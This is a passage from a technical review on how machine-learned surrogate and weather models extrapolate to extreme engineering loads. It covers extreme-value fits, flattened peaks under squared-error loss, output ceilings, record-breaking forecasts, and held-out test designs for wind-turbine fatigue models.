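The conventional way to extrapolate is extreme-value theory. In one common version, the engineer takes every measurement X above a high threshold u and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses:

P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how far a typical exceedance reaches above the threshold, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail dies out. A negative ξ implies an upper limit, and a positive ξ gives a heavy tail with no limit. If the load exceeds the threshold λ times a year on average, the load with return period T is

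u + (σ/ξ)·[(λT)^ξ − 1].

Suppose gusts exceed 30 m/s once a year on average and σ is 3 m/s.

| Shape ξ | 50-year gust | 700-year gust | 700-year pressure relative to ξ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 39.7 m/s | 44.4 m/s | 0.80 |
| 0 | 41.7 m/s | 49.7 m/s | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 44.4 m/s | 57.8 m/s | 1.35 |

Forty exceedances are too few to distinguish these curves, because the standard error of ξ is about 0.16 at that sample size. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, measured the problem for heat waves in a simplified climate model, where 50,000 simulated summers supplied the true return periods. They fitted the distribution to 100 separate samples of 400 summers. The range of estimates included the true return periods even for the rarest events, but the estimates varied so much between samples that no single fit was reliable.

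Extreme-value theory explicitly assumes that exceedances are independent, the climate is steady, the threshold is high enough for the formula to hold, and the rarest events belong to the same population as the recorded ones. An engineer can dispute any of these assumptions, for instance by pointing out that Houston's record mixes hurricanes with thunderstorms. A learned model's predictions for loads beyond its data also depend on assumptions, but these are implicit in its architecture and training.

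### Squared error and flattened peaks

Many learned models are trained to minimise the average squared error. For given inputs x, the expected error of a single prediction c is

E[(Y − c)² | x] = Var(Y | x) + (E[Y | x] − c)².

The first term does not depend on c, so the best prediction is the conditional mean, E[Y | x]. Suppose a storm will hit one of five towns, each equally likely, and bring winds of 50 m/s to that town and 15 m/s to the other four. The best forecast under squared error is 22 m/s for every town. No town will have 22 m/s winds, and the forecast does not show that one town will have 50 m/s winds.

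This flattening also happens in familiar conditions, wherever the inputs leave the outcome uncertain, and it can look like a failure to extrapolate. Suppose the inputs explain half the variance of a normally distributed load. When the load is 2 units above its mean, the best possible forecasts are on average 1 unit above the mean. When the load is 4 units above, they are on average 2 units above. Even the best possible forecasts therefore fall further short as events become more extreme, by 1 unit in the first case and 2 in the second.

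A model that predicts the whole range of outcomes avoids the problem. Ground-motion models do this in a simple way, by providing a mean and a scatter σ, which hazard analysts combine. A surrogate that returns only a best estimate omits the scatter an engineer would need to do the same.

### Common events and the training loss

Training minimises an average over all cases, and mild events make up most of that average. If a training set has 10,000 mild records with a squared error of 0.6 each and 20 strong ones with a squared error of 2.0 each, the strong records contribute 40 to a total of 6,040. Reducing the squared errors on the mild records by 1% would lower the total by 60, while predicting every strong record perfectly would lower it by only 40. When a model has limited capacity, training will therefore use that capacity to fit the mild events.

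### Output ceilings

Some models cannot predict a value larger than the largest in their training data, whatever their inputs. A random forest is one, because its prediction is an average of outcomes from its training cases. If the largest inter-storey drift in the training set is 2%, the forest will predict at most 2%, even for a ground motion twice as strong as any in that set.

Neural networks can have ceilings too. Hydrologists often predict river flow from rainfall with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a running memory of past inputs. Each memory unit outputs the product of a number between 0 and 1 and a number between −1 and 1, so its output h_j always lies between −1 and 1. If a final linear layer with weights w_j and offset b turns these outputs into flow, then

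flow = b + Σ w_j·h_j ≤ b + Σ |w_j|.

Training fixes the weights, and with them the ceiling. More rain can push the units closer to their limits but not past them.

*HydroTuring* (2026), a benchmark of physical consistency, tested a publicly released LSTM for flood forecasting on artificial storms up to ten times the largest storm. Only 35 mm (7%) of the 526 mm of added rain became runoff. In another of the benchmark's checks, runoff was 34% of the rain, and a real catchment usually sheds a larger share as its soil fills. Predicted daily runoff even fell slightly after an extra 120 mm of rain. These results are consistent with a model close to its ceiling, but a shortage of extreme storms in training could have a similar effect. The inputs were also artificial, so the model was simulating an average catchment.

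The highest flow a model can predict is sometimes well above the largest flow in its training data. *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020) reports that an LSTM extrapolated well to Hurricane Harvey with suitable regularisation and well-chosen rain gauges, even though low flows dominated its training data.

A model whose predictions have no ceiling can still extrapolate badly. Networks built from the common ReLU function, which is flat below zero and a straight line above it, eventually predict along a straight line as inputs move beyond the training data. A steel frame's response is not linear once it yields, so such a surrogate could overestimate or underestimate it.

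### Record-breaking weather

The largest body of evidence on how machine-learned models handle extremes comes from weather forecasting. Most learned weather models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Researchers can compare these models' forecasts with the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

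Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) made the first global comparison of learned and physics-based forecasts of record-breaking events. According to Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond the record*, Zhang's team took local records for heat, cold and wind from 1979 to 2017 and tested how well three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) forecast later events that broke them. The learned models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. ECMWF's physics-based forecast did better. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have a structural limit on extrapolation.

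Van Velthoven and colleagues object that all three models give a single forecast close to the conditional mean, so even a perfect model of that kind would be expected to show growing underprediction. The physics-based forecast can retain peaks because it represents one possible course of the weather. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports the objection. After every forecast received the same statistical recalibration, the learned models were more informative about extremes than the physics-based ones in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds.

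Newer learned models produce ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of these models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, using a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. For heat two days ahead, the learned models scored 18% to 34% better at the old record and 55% to 62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. The standard deviation here measures how much the local maximum for each calendar month varies from year to year.

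The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because only 28 cases in the year were that extreme, counting each grid cell and time separately. The physics-based ensemble also overestimated the probability of such heat by a factor of about eight, so a learned model could score better largely by avoiding false alarms.

The results were mixed for wind, which matters more to structural engineers. In two-day forecasts of wind at the old record, three of the four learned models scored 16% to 19% better, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts of wind two standard deviations beyond the record, only one of the four still had an advantage.

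Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, measured how often heat records in 2022 were hotter than every member of a forecast ensemble. This happened for 39% to 45% of records with the physics-based ensemble and 9% to 21% with two learned ones. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, so much of the gap on this measure came from errors that forecasters can correct. The learned models still did better on scores that also count false alarms.

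Those figures use a gridded analysis as the truth. Against measurements at 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles missed 50% to 52% of records and the physics-based ensemble missed 62% to 63%. The station figures are more relevant to a building because it also stands at one point, whereas a grid value is an average over a cell.

Which events count as records depends on the dataset. Two standard gridded datasets contained about 623,000 and 796,000 record-breaking cases for 2022, but only 317,000 appeared in both, and the ranking of the models changed with the dataset. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether learned models can forecast tropical cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record.

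### Local records with precedents elsewhere

In April 2024, Dubai received roughly twice as much rain as the largest regional value in the training data of two machine-learned weather models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS. Both models forecast the event up to eight days ahead, according to a study described in the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). The study attributes this to "translocation", in which the models apply what they learned from similar weather systems in other regions.

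Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite case, an event with no precedent anywhere in the training data, by training a weather model without the strongest tropical cyclones. Tsao and colleagues report that the model could not forecast Category 5 storms, and Sun and colleagues concluded that such models cannot extrapolate from weaker cyclones. Together, the two results suggest that a record-breaking load is much less of a problem if the training data contain the same kind of event from another place. A global dataset is therefore useful even to an engineer working on one site, provided that local ground or terrain doesn't change the relation the model learns.

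Forecasting one storm well is weak evidence that learned models predict rain well in general. In August 2025 a learned model forecast 200 to 300 mm of rain in a day near Hong Kong about a week ahead, which was the right order of magnitude. ECMWF's physics-based forecast stayed below 100 mm, according to *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China* (2025). But *MAUSAM* (2025) found that over the whole 2022 monsoon in India, every learned model it tested predicted days with more than 50 mm of rain too rarely and lighter rain too often. Engineers need accurate frequencies to estimate a design rainfall.

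### Cyclone position and cyclone strength

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results from 178 tropical cyclones. For storms in 2025, they compared how much probability each ensemble assigned near the storm's observed position. FGN, a learned model, did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data to score. FGN also located the regions of strongest wind more accurately.

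Its peak winds were still too weak, as were GenCast's, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The training data may be partly responsible, though Chalumeau and colleagues did not isolate this cause. ERA5 itself underestimates the maximum winds in cyclones, so a model can reproduce its peaks perfectly and still underestimate the load. Both learned models produced storms close to ERA5's in strength, even after further training on a dataset with stronger winds.

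The evaluation doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' result. Its cyclones were rare, but nobody had removed storms of similar strength from the training data.

### Forecast skill and hazard skill

A weather forecast starts from the observed atmosphere, which already contains the early stages of any storm due in the next few days, so the model only has to predict how they develop. A design load depends on how often such storms begin over centuries, which forecasting tests don't measure.

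Lancelin and colleagues tested both abilities in one model. They trained a fast machine-learned emulator on 100 years of output from the simplified climate model and used it to generate 50,000 summers. The emulator got both the average and the variability of heat waves wrong, so its return periods were wrong even for events that recur every few decades. Its estimate for France was right at a return period of about 2,000 years, but only because the true and predicted curves crossed there, so checking that return period alone would not have revealed the errors.

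The same emulator was very useful for guiding simulations. Lancelin and colleagues ran 400 simulations with the physics-based model, pausing them at intervals so that the emulator could forecast which were heading towards extreme heat. The algorithm duplicated those, stopped others, and tracked these changes to keep the final probabilities unbiased. This gave accurate return periods up to 50,000 years and, for rare events, required around a hundredth of the computation of direct simulation. At 10,000 years, extreme-value fits had up to four times as much uncertainty as this method.

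The method works because the physics-based model produces every heat wave, so a poor forecast from the emulator wastes computing time but does not bias the result. Any error in the physics-based model still affects the results, and Lancelin and colleagues did not examine how closely their simplified climate matches the real one.

Good forecasts are weak evidence that a machine-learned weather model's physics would hold up over a simulation of many centuries. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to run the weather backwards, which should be practically impossible because friction and mixing destroy information about the past. The networks had skill up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days forward. They attribute this to training data that omit small, fast motions, so small errors grow too slowly in the networks. When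 they ran Pangu-Weather in one-hour steps instead of 24-hour steps, small errors grew more realistically, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

A façade designer needs a three-second gust at one address, but the wind forecasts in Van Velthoven and colleagues' comparison are values on a grid with cells of 1.5 degrees, well over 100 kilometres from north to south.

### Too few strong earthquakes

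Earthquake data have the same imbalance, with very few recordings made close to a large rupture. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Sreenath, Gatti and Jehel (2025) assembled 20,998 recordings from seven regions to train a ground-motion model. Only the Chinese, New Zealand and Turkish data reach magnitude 7.8.

As a remedy, they gave each recording a weight in the training loss. One part of the weight rises as recordings of similar magnitude and distance become scarcer, and the other rises with the peak acceleration that a simple formula predicts for that magnitude and distance. They also retrained the models without any recordings made within 100 kilometres of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more. The table gives mean squared errors in natural-log units.

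| Training loss | Training data | All test recordings | Magnitude 7.8 or more, within 20 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary squared error | Complete | 0.602 | 1.161 |
| Weighted | Complete | 0.624 | 0.672 |
| Ordinary squared error | Strong nearby recordings removed | 0.637 | 1.401 |
| Weighted | Strong nearby recordings removed | 0.641 | 0.907 |

With complete data, weighting reduced the typical error near the largest earthquakes from a factor of about 2.9 to 2.3, while raising the overall error by less than 4%. An engineer would normally accept this trade-off because the extra error falls mostly on shaking too weak to govern a design.

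The near-fault scores in the first two rows include recordings from the training set, so they partly measure fit. The last two rows are a better test, and weighting still helped there. However, the training data could still include distant recordings of the same great earthquakes, so the models had to extrapolate to shorter distances but not necessarily to unseen magnitudes. Sreenath and colleagues also chose this version of the weighting for its results on strong recordings. Another version, which put more emphasis on scarcity, barely improved the near-fault score with complete data (1.137).

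Weighting cannot add information to the training data. Twenty recordings of one earthquake share the same source, so giving them more influence may make the model fit that earthquake's peculiarities. Sreenath and colleagues cite Kubo and colleagues (2020), who found that weighting by peak acceleration led to overfitting. Kubo and colleagues switched to a conventional ground-motion formula and used machine learning only to predict its errors, so the formula mainly determines the predictions where data are lacking.

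A response surrogate is easier to fix because its training data come from simulations, and an engineer can run more of them at high intensity. Ishikawa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning-Based Surrogate Modeling for Nonlinear Time-History Response Analysis*, built a surrogate for a 20-storey steel frame at a site with 250,476 simulated ground motions, representing 10,000 periods of 50 years. Most of the motions were weak, so a random selection seldom included a strong one, and surrogates trained on random selections predicted the frame's response to strong shaking poorly.

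The ground motions for training were selected by farthest-point sampling, which plots each motion by its peak acceleration and peak velocity, then repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. This spreads the training set evenly from weak motions to strong ones. A first network was trained on 1,200 motions applied to a simple oscillator, then adapted to the full frame using only 20 computationally intensive simulations.

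Such a selection greatly overrepresents strong shaking. This does little harm, because the surrogate only has to learn how the frame responds to a given motion. The engineer then runs the surrogate on all 250,476 motions, which restores the correct frequencies.

On 10,000 randomly chosen motions, the surrogate reproduced the distribution of peak responses with a slight underestimate. Its accuracy under the strongest shaking is less certain. The separate 60-motion validation set contained few strong motions because most had been used for training, and Ishikawa and colleagues say it is too small to fully evaluate the surrogate under such shaking. A fairer procedure would set aside strong motions for testing before choosing the training set. The simulated earthquakes also go no higher than magnitude 6.8, so a larger one would fall outside the range of the training data however well the motions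 were selected.

### Generating storms that nobody has seen

Some learned models produce new extremes directly. Tsao and colleagues trained StormGen, a diffusion model, on storms from a ten-year archive. It normally takes the first six hours of a storm, plus a requested duration and severity, and generates the remaining hours of rainfall across southeast Texas.

StormGen was trained without the 96 storm windows that had the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and then tested on them. It generated 32 versions of each storm from the opening rainfall and a general instruction to produce an extreme storm. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity.

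For Harvey, Tsao and colleagues gave StormGen a single hour of rain from around landfall and generated 64 continuations. Over two watersheds north of central Houston, the median rainfall in the next 24 hours was 268 mm, and one continuation in ten exceeded about 460 mm. The reference value was 168 mm, which came from a weather model that takes in observations, not from direct measurement. The median was therefore 60% too high, though the true storm was within the generated range. Tsao and colleagues acknowledge that StormGen favours long, wet storms and that its frequencies need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate return periods.

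StormGen succeeded when instructed to produce an extreme storm, which shows that it can generate a plausible storm of a requested severity. This is an easier task than working out how severe a storm the region can produce.

Complete storms are still useful because a flood depends on more than total rainfall. Tsao and colleagues scaled 39 historical rainfall patterns to the same 24-hour depth of 429 mm and ran them through a simple flood model. The middle 80% of peak flows ranged from 4,090 to 10,135 cubic metres per second. A conventional design storm with the same depth, spread evenly over the area, produced a peak of 4,642, near the bottom of that range.

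In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for initial conditions that would produce a chosen grey swan, a plausible extreme event that has not yet happened, instead of sampling many storms. They started from the weather two days before Hurricane Fiona reached Canada in 2022 and used NeuralGCM, a partly learned weather model, to calculate how small changes in the initial conditions would affect the outcome. They then used an optimiser to adjust those conditions 1,000 times towards a deep storm on the American east coast, with a penalty for large changes.

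The altered Fiona turned west, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, lower than Sandy's 940. The 919 figure depends heavily on the size of the penalty. It was 940 hPa with a penalty five times as large and 896 hPa with none. The model's grid was far too coarse to resolve the core of a hurricane. In the unaltered forecast, Fiona's pressure was mostly about 985 to 990 hPa, while the real storm's was about 930 to 935.

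### Checking an event without a record

Hakim and Agrawal had no measurements of such a storm to compare with theirs, so they checked the pocket of cold upper air that strengthened it. That air reached −22 °C, while the coldest value that weather balloons had recorded in Virginia for the same date and hour was −21 °C, so the storm needed conditions at about the limit of a 60-year record. They also repeated the forecast on a finer grid, which gave a pressure of 929 hPa.

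A storm can pass checks of internal consistency and still have the wrong strength, which matters more to a structural engineer. In Chalumeau and colleagues' cyclones, the rank correlations between pressure and wind speed were −0.83 and −0.84 in the learned models, close to the −0.88 in the reference data, but the models' winds were too weak.

Estimating the probability of such a storm is even harder. Hakim and Agrawal ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes to the starting conditions, similar in size to their optimised changes, and none came close to the grey swan. The storm is therefore unlikely from that starting point, but calculating its return period would also require knowing how often suitable starting points occur.

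Engineers can test estimated frequencies without waiting centuries by pooling data from many sites. If the estimated 100-year loads at 500 independent sites are correct, about 50 exceedances should occur among them in ten years. A count of 100 would be strong evidence that the estimates are too low. Real sites share storms, so 500 of them provide less information than 500 independent sites would. The test also weakens quickly for rarer loads, because the same sites should produce only about seven exceedances of a 700-year load in ten years.

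A generated storm can still be used as a stress test even if its frequency has not been tested. An engineer can apply it to a finished design to see which part fails first and whether strengthening that part would be cheap.

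## Testing a model on conditions withheld from training

Before relying on a learned model, engineers can measure how well it predicts outcomes at another site or under a stronger load. They withhold some of the data, train the model on the rest, and compare its predictions with the withheld outcomes. The result depends heavily on which data they withhold.

### What a random split measures

The usual way to divide data for testing is a random split, which assigns each record to the training set or the test set by chance. But engineering records come in groups. One earthquake produces recordings at many stations, one station records many earthquakes, and one simulation of a turbine tower gives the fatigue damage at every height. A random split puts records from the same group in both sets, so the test cases closely resemble the training cases.

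Suppose that, in natural-log units, repeatable differences between sites have a standard deviation of 0.4 and all other errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. A model that receives coordinates and has many records per site can learn each site's correction, so its error under a random split is about 0.3, a typical factor of 1.35. At a new site the model has no correction, and the error rises to √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, a factor of 1.65. Testing on more records from the old sites would give a more precise estimate of the error at those sites, but would not measure the error at new ones.

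A model can identify a site even without its coordinates. In data from 20 wind farms, water depth and tower height may be enough to tell every farm apart.

A random split is a fair test if the tool will be used only on the structures that supplied its data. For example, an operator who wants to fill gaps in the load measurements from one instrumented turbine doesn't need evidence that the tool works on other turbines.

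### Matching the withheld data to the claim

A held-out test withholds whole groups, and the choice of group determines what a good result means.

| Withheld from training | Claim that a good result supports | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| All records from some sites | The model works at a new site in the same region | Other regions |
| All records of some earthquakes or storms | The model works in the next event at the recorded sites | Sites without records |
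| A whole region | The model works in a similar region that supplied no data | Regions with different geology or climate |
| A structure | The model works for a new design of the same general kind | New weather or ground |
| The strongest loads | The model works somewhat beyond the strongest load in its training data | Loads far beyond that |
| The latest years | The model keeps working as conditions drift | Sudden changes |

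Thorossian recommends testing seismic models on stations, regions and later periods withheld from training. He also suggests reporting accuracy by distance and signal-to-noise ratio to show where a model fails.

Withholding one kind of group can leave another kind in both the training and test sets. If an engineer withholds only stations, the training set still contains other recordings of the test earthquakes, which reveal those earthquakes' between-event terms. A test of new sites in future earthquakes has to withhold both stations and earthquakes, which leaves many records unusable. For example, if 100 stations each recorded the same 50 earthquakes, withholding 20 stations and 10 earthquakes leaves 3,200 of the 5,000 records for training and 200 for testing. The engineer can't use the other 1,600 for either purpose, because each combines a withheld station with a training earthquake or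 a training station with a withheld earthquake.

Developers also need to keep the test data out of every earlier decision, such as how to scale the inputs or when to stop training. If a developer tries 50 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score, that score tends to overstate how well the model will perform on new data, an effect called the optimiser's curse.

### How FLOATBench labels its test points

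Ribeiro and colleagues built FLOATBench to compare fatigue surrogates on the original 22 MW floating tower and its two redesigns. The dataset contains 19,404 ten-minute simulations. Each tower is simulated under 1,078 combinations of wind speed, wave height and wave period, with six random wind records per combination. Each simulation gives the damage at 30 heights, for a total of 582,120 results.

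A surrogate receives seven inputs: the mean and standard deviation of the wind speed, the wave height and period, and the height, radius and wall thickness of the tower section. It predicts the cube root of the damage, which is proportional to the damage-equivalent load (DEL) when the fatigue exponent is 3.

The 22 wind speeds run from 3.5 to 24.5 m/s in steps of 1 m/s. Each wind speed has seven wave heights, and each height has seven periods. Ribeiro and colleagues withhold the lowest wind speed, the highest and two in the middle. They also withhold the lowest, middle and highest wave heights at each wind speed, and the lowest, middle and highest periods at each height. They keep all six wind records for a given combination of wind speed, wave height and period on the same side of the split. About 27% of the results remain for training.

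They then label every test point, once for wind and once for waves:

1. They put the inputs on a common scale and find the distance from each training point to its nearest neighbour. The average of these distances is the typical spacing.
2. They measure the distance from each test point to the nearest training point and divide it by the typical spacing. A result of 0.5 or less makes the point "in-train". Anything larger makes it "interpolation" for the time being.
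3. They draw an outline around the training points that can follow inward curves. A test point outside this outline, by more than a small tolerance, becomes "extrapolation".

For wind, the typical spacing is 0.099. A test point 0.04 from its nearest training point has a ratio of 0.40 and counts as in-train. A point 0.08 away has a ratio of 0.81 and counts as interpolation, or as extrapolation if it lies outside the outline. Combining the wind and wave labels gives nine groups, and the hardest is extrapolation in both.

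The benchmark has three protocols. The first is a random split with the same amount of training data. Under this split, 86% of the test points are in-train for both wind and waves, the rest are interpolation for waves, and none are extrapolation. The second uses the labelled split described above. In the third, the models train on two towers and predict the remaining one.

### New weather for the same tower

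Ribeiro and colleagues trained 82 to 96 models per tower for each of the first two protocols. They ranked the models by relative L² error, √(Σ(ŷ − y)²/Σy²), where y is the simulated load and ŷ is the prediction.

| | Original tower | First redesign | Final redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest error, random split | 1.9% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Lowest error, labelled split, all test points | 6.3% | 6.9% | 7.0% |
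| Rank of that overall winner when wind and waves both extrapolate | 23 | 11 | 11 |
| Lowest error when wind and waves both extrapolate | 5.4% | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Overall rank of the model with that error | 79 | 73 | 69 |

With the random split, the ten best models for each tower all had errors of about 2% to 4%, but their errors differed more with the labelled split. The best model overall on each tower was a weighted combination of other models. When both wind and waves were outside the training range, its error was at least 1.5 times that of the most accurate model under those conditions, which was the same neural network on all three towers.

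An engineer who chose the model with the best overall score would therefore have the wrong model for the edge of the range. Joint extrapolation makes up only 5% of the test points, so it has little effect on the overall ranking. The weights in the combined model probably matter too, because the software chose them by accuracy on data within the training range.

The network's 5.4% is slightly optimistic because it is the best of 95 scores on the same test points. The network is unlikely to have done best on all three towers by luck, although the three results are not fully independent because the towers share the same wind and wave conditions.

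Nearly all the difficulty came from wind. Depending on the type of model, the average percentage error was 6 to 20 times higher for wind speeds outside the training range than for those inside it. Extrapolating to new wave conditions raised the error by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.4. The training data covered wind speeds of 4.5 to 23.5 m/s, and the test went just 1 m/s past each end.

However, the factor of 6 to 20 overstates the danger to the tower, because an average percentage error counts light and heavy loads equally. Suppose a model is wrong by 5 on a load of 100 and by 0.5 on a load of 1. Its average percentage error is 27.5%, while its relative L² error is 5%. The wind extrapolation group includes the lightest winds, which cause little damage, so large percentage errors in those winds would hardly change the predicted life.

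The benchmark does not show why the result for waves is flat. The models may extrapolate well to new waves, or waves may contribute so little to this tower's fatigue that poor extrapolation adds little error.

### A new tower in the same weather

In the third protocol, the result depended on which tower the models had not seen.

| Training towers | Test tower | Lowest relative L² error |
|---|---|---|
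| Original and first redesign | Final redesign | 0.067 |
| Original and final redesign | First redesign | 0.098 |
| Both redesigns | Original | 0.423 |

The best model for the original tower explained only 7% of the variation in its loads. Eight of the ten best models did worse than predicting the average load every time. The errors were mostly underpredictions, averaging 33% for the best model. A uniform 33% underestimate of the damage-equivalent load would mean underestimating fatigue damage by 70%.

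Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the failure to the original tower's distinct shape and wider range of damage. Its wall is 66 mm thick at the base, compared with 118 mm and 124 mm in the redesigns, so the models had to extrapolate in thickness. Resonance is another likely cause. The original tower's natural frequency is 0.336 Hz, close to the 0.35 Hz at which the blades pass it, while the redesigns have natural frequencies of 0.54 and 0.57 Hz. The models' seven inputs do not include natural frequency, and neither training tower was near resonance, so the models had no examples of its effect to learn from.

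The two better results are weaker evidence of transfer than they look, because each training set included the other redesign, which is similar to the test tower. Training on the original tower alone and predicting a redesign would be a harder test and closer to ordinary design work. All three towers also have the same floating platform and controller, so even the 0.423 result does not measure transfer to another make of turbine.

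### Unfamiliar seas for one turbine

A second offshore study seems to contradict FLOATBench. In *Hybrid state-space and attention neural operators for nonlinear structural dynamics*, Stamou, Teixeira and colleagues (2026) developed DeepOJamba, a network that converts full time histories of wind and waves into full time histories of the loads in a structure. They applied it to a 15 MW turbine on a monopile, a single large steel tube driven into the seabed. Of their 2,960 simulations, they used 1,803 for training, 257 for validation and 450 for an ordinary test. The remaining 450 had combinations of wave height and period excluded from the training data.

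The training range for wave period depends on wave height, and for 4-metre waves it is 7 to 15 seconds. Half of the unfamiliar seas had shorter periods, which make the waves steeper, and half had longer ones, as in ocean swell.

| Test seas | Average error in fatigue load | Average error in peak load |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9.4% | 6.0% |
| All unfamiliar | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| Steeper waves | 8.2% | 5.8% |
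| Longer swell | 11.4% | 6.7% |

The rise of 0.4 percentage points in fatigue error is an average of two opposite changes. Compared with seas like those in the training data, the error was lower in steeper waves and 2 points higher in long swell, where it was 11.4%. For an engineer working on a coast exposed to swell, the 11.4% is more relevant than the average.

In 150 of the 450 cases in the familiar test set, the wind and waves matched those in a training or validation simulation except for wave direction. The fatigue error in these cases was 8.6%. In the other 300 it was 9.8%, the same as in the unfamiliar seas. The comparison is inexact because the mix of wave directions also differed, and DeepOJamba is less accurate for some directions than for others.

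Stamou and colleagues say their result is conditional on the controller, the turbulence model and the range of angles between wind and waves staying as they were in training. Wind speeds also stayed within the training range, and the structure was unchanged, including the 30-metre water depth and a base clamped rigidly to the seabed with no soil model. The test therefore changed only the waves, and FLOATBench's errors were also nearly constant across wave conditions. The two studies agree better than their headline figures suggest, and neither gives reason to expect DeepOJamba to stay accurate outside the range of wind speeds it was trained on.

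A model can be too inaccurate to use even if its error barely rises under unfamiliar conditions. The error of one competing network in the study fell from 25.7% to 24.3% in the unfamiliar seas but was still far too high for design.

DeepOJamba has a more serious weakness in sea conditions like those it was trained on, where on average it underpredicts the fatigue load in all eight of the quantities it reports. The shortfall is 1.7% to 9.1% for the bending and overturning moments, but for the shear force at the seabed it is 14.8% in the wind direction and 19.7% across it. With a fatigue exponent of 3, underpredicting the load by 19.7% means underestimating the damage by 48%. Stamou and colleagues attribute the shear errors to the smoothing of rapid fluctuations. They advise engineers to calibrate each load separately or make an explicit allowance for underprediction.

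### From four turbines to 32

Bellini, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Surrogate-Model for Real-Time Loads Prediction in Floating Wind Farms*, found two models that looked identical in a random-split test but behaved very differently in a new setting. They wanted to predict damage-equivalent loads (DELs) in a farm where turbines stand in each other's wakes, the slower and more turbulent air downwind of a rotor. Simulating a whole farm takes a lot of computing, so they first trained a neural network on 25,515 simulations of a single turbine, then trained a second model to correct its predictions using 2,700 simulations of four turbines.

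Bellini and colleagues tried two kinds of correction, a second neural network and Gaussian process regression. On randomly withheld cases, both reduced the error in blade load from 5.5% to about 2% (1.95% and 1.97%). They then applied both corrections to four simulations of a 32-turbine farm.

| Case | Blade: no correction | Blade: Gaussian process | Blade: neural network | Tower: no correction | Tower: Gaussian process | Tower: neural network |
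|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind along the rows | 1.6% | 6.3% | 1.2% | 16.0% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Wind at 8° to the rows | 4.6% | 13.6% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| The same, with turbines turned to steer wakes | 3.1% | 10.2% | 5.4% | 13.2% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| The same, with a new sea state | 2.6% | 9.5% | 5.3% | 16.0% | 8.2% | 9.9% |

For blades, the Gaussian process made the predictions worse in every case. The neural correction did better, but it improved on the uncorrected model only when the wind blew along the rows. For towers, both corrections improved the predictions in all four cases.

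The length scales of the fitted Gaussian processes may explain why blades and towers differ. A Gaussian process has a length scale for each input, which sets how far a training point's influence extends. In the blade model, the length scale for the first network's prediction was 0.060 in standardised units, so a training point 0.2 units away has a correlation of 0.004 with a new case, even if every other input matches. In the tower model, the length scale was 0.586, which gives a correlation of 0.94 at the same distance. In the large farm, the first network's blade predictions fell outside the range on which the correction had been fitted, so the blade model had almost no training points close enough to use.

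All four farm simulations had the same average wind speed, 8 m/s, and the same turbulence. They show that testing on the random split missed a problem, but not how often the neural correction would be the better choice at other wind speeds.

### Wind pressure on unfamiliar buildings

Few comparable tests exist for wind pressure on buildings, which depends heavily on the shape of the building and its surroundings. *Investigation of wind pressures on tall building under interference effects* (2019), an early example, compares four kinds of model on a tower with one neighbouring building. The researchers withheld six wind-tunnel cases from training. In one, the neighbour stood five building widths away along one axis and three along the other, with the wind at 350°. The models reproduced the uneven pressure on the two side walls, and a generative adversarial network, which learns by competing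 against a second network, came closest to the measurements in at least one of the cases.

The withheld cases differed in the neighbour's position and the wind angle. Success on them supports using the model for other positions of one neighbour, but it is little help to a designer whose tower has a different plan or stands among a dozen buildings of mixed height. A test for those uses would have to withhold entire building shapes and neighbourhoods.

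Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on cars in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*. They trained five surrogates on one family of saloon cars and applied them to four other datasets. One surrogate's pressure error rose from 0.042 on the original cars to 1.020 on another set of road cars and 0.733 on a set of sport utility vehicles. Retraining it on ten simulations of the sport utility vehicles reduced its error on them to 0.097, but an identical network trained from scratch on the same ten simulations reached 0.103, so the earlier training had contributed very little.

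The 24-fold rise comes from cars rather than buildings, and it is not the effect of shape alone, because the flow solver and turbulence model also changed. It is still a reason to doubt, without a test, that a pressure model trained on one family of towers will work on another.

### Tests that are too easy

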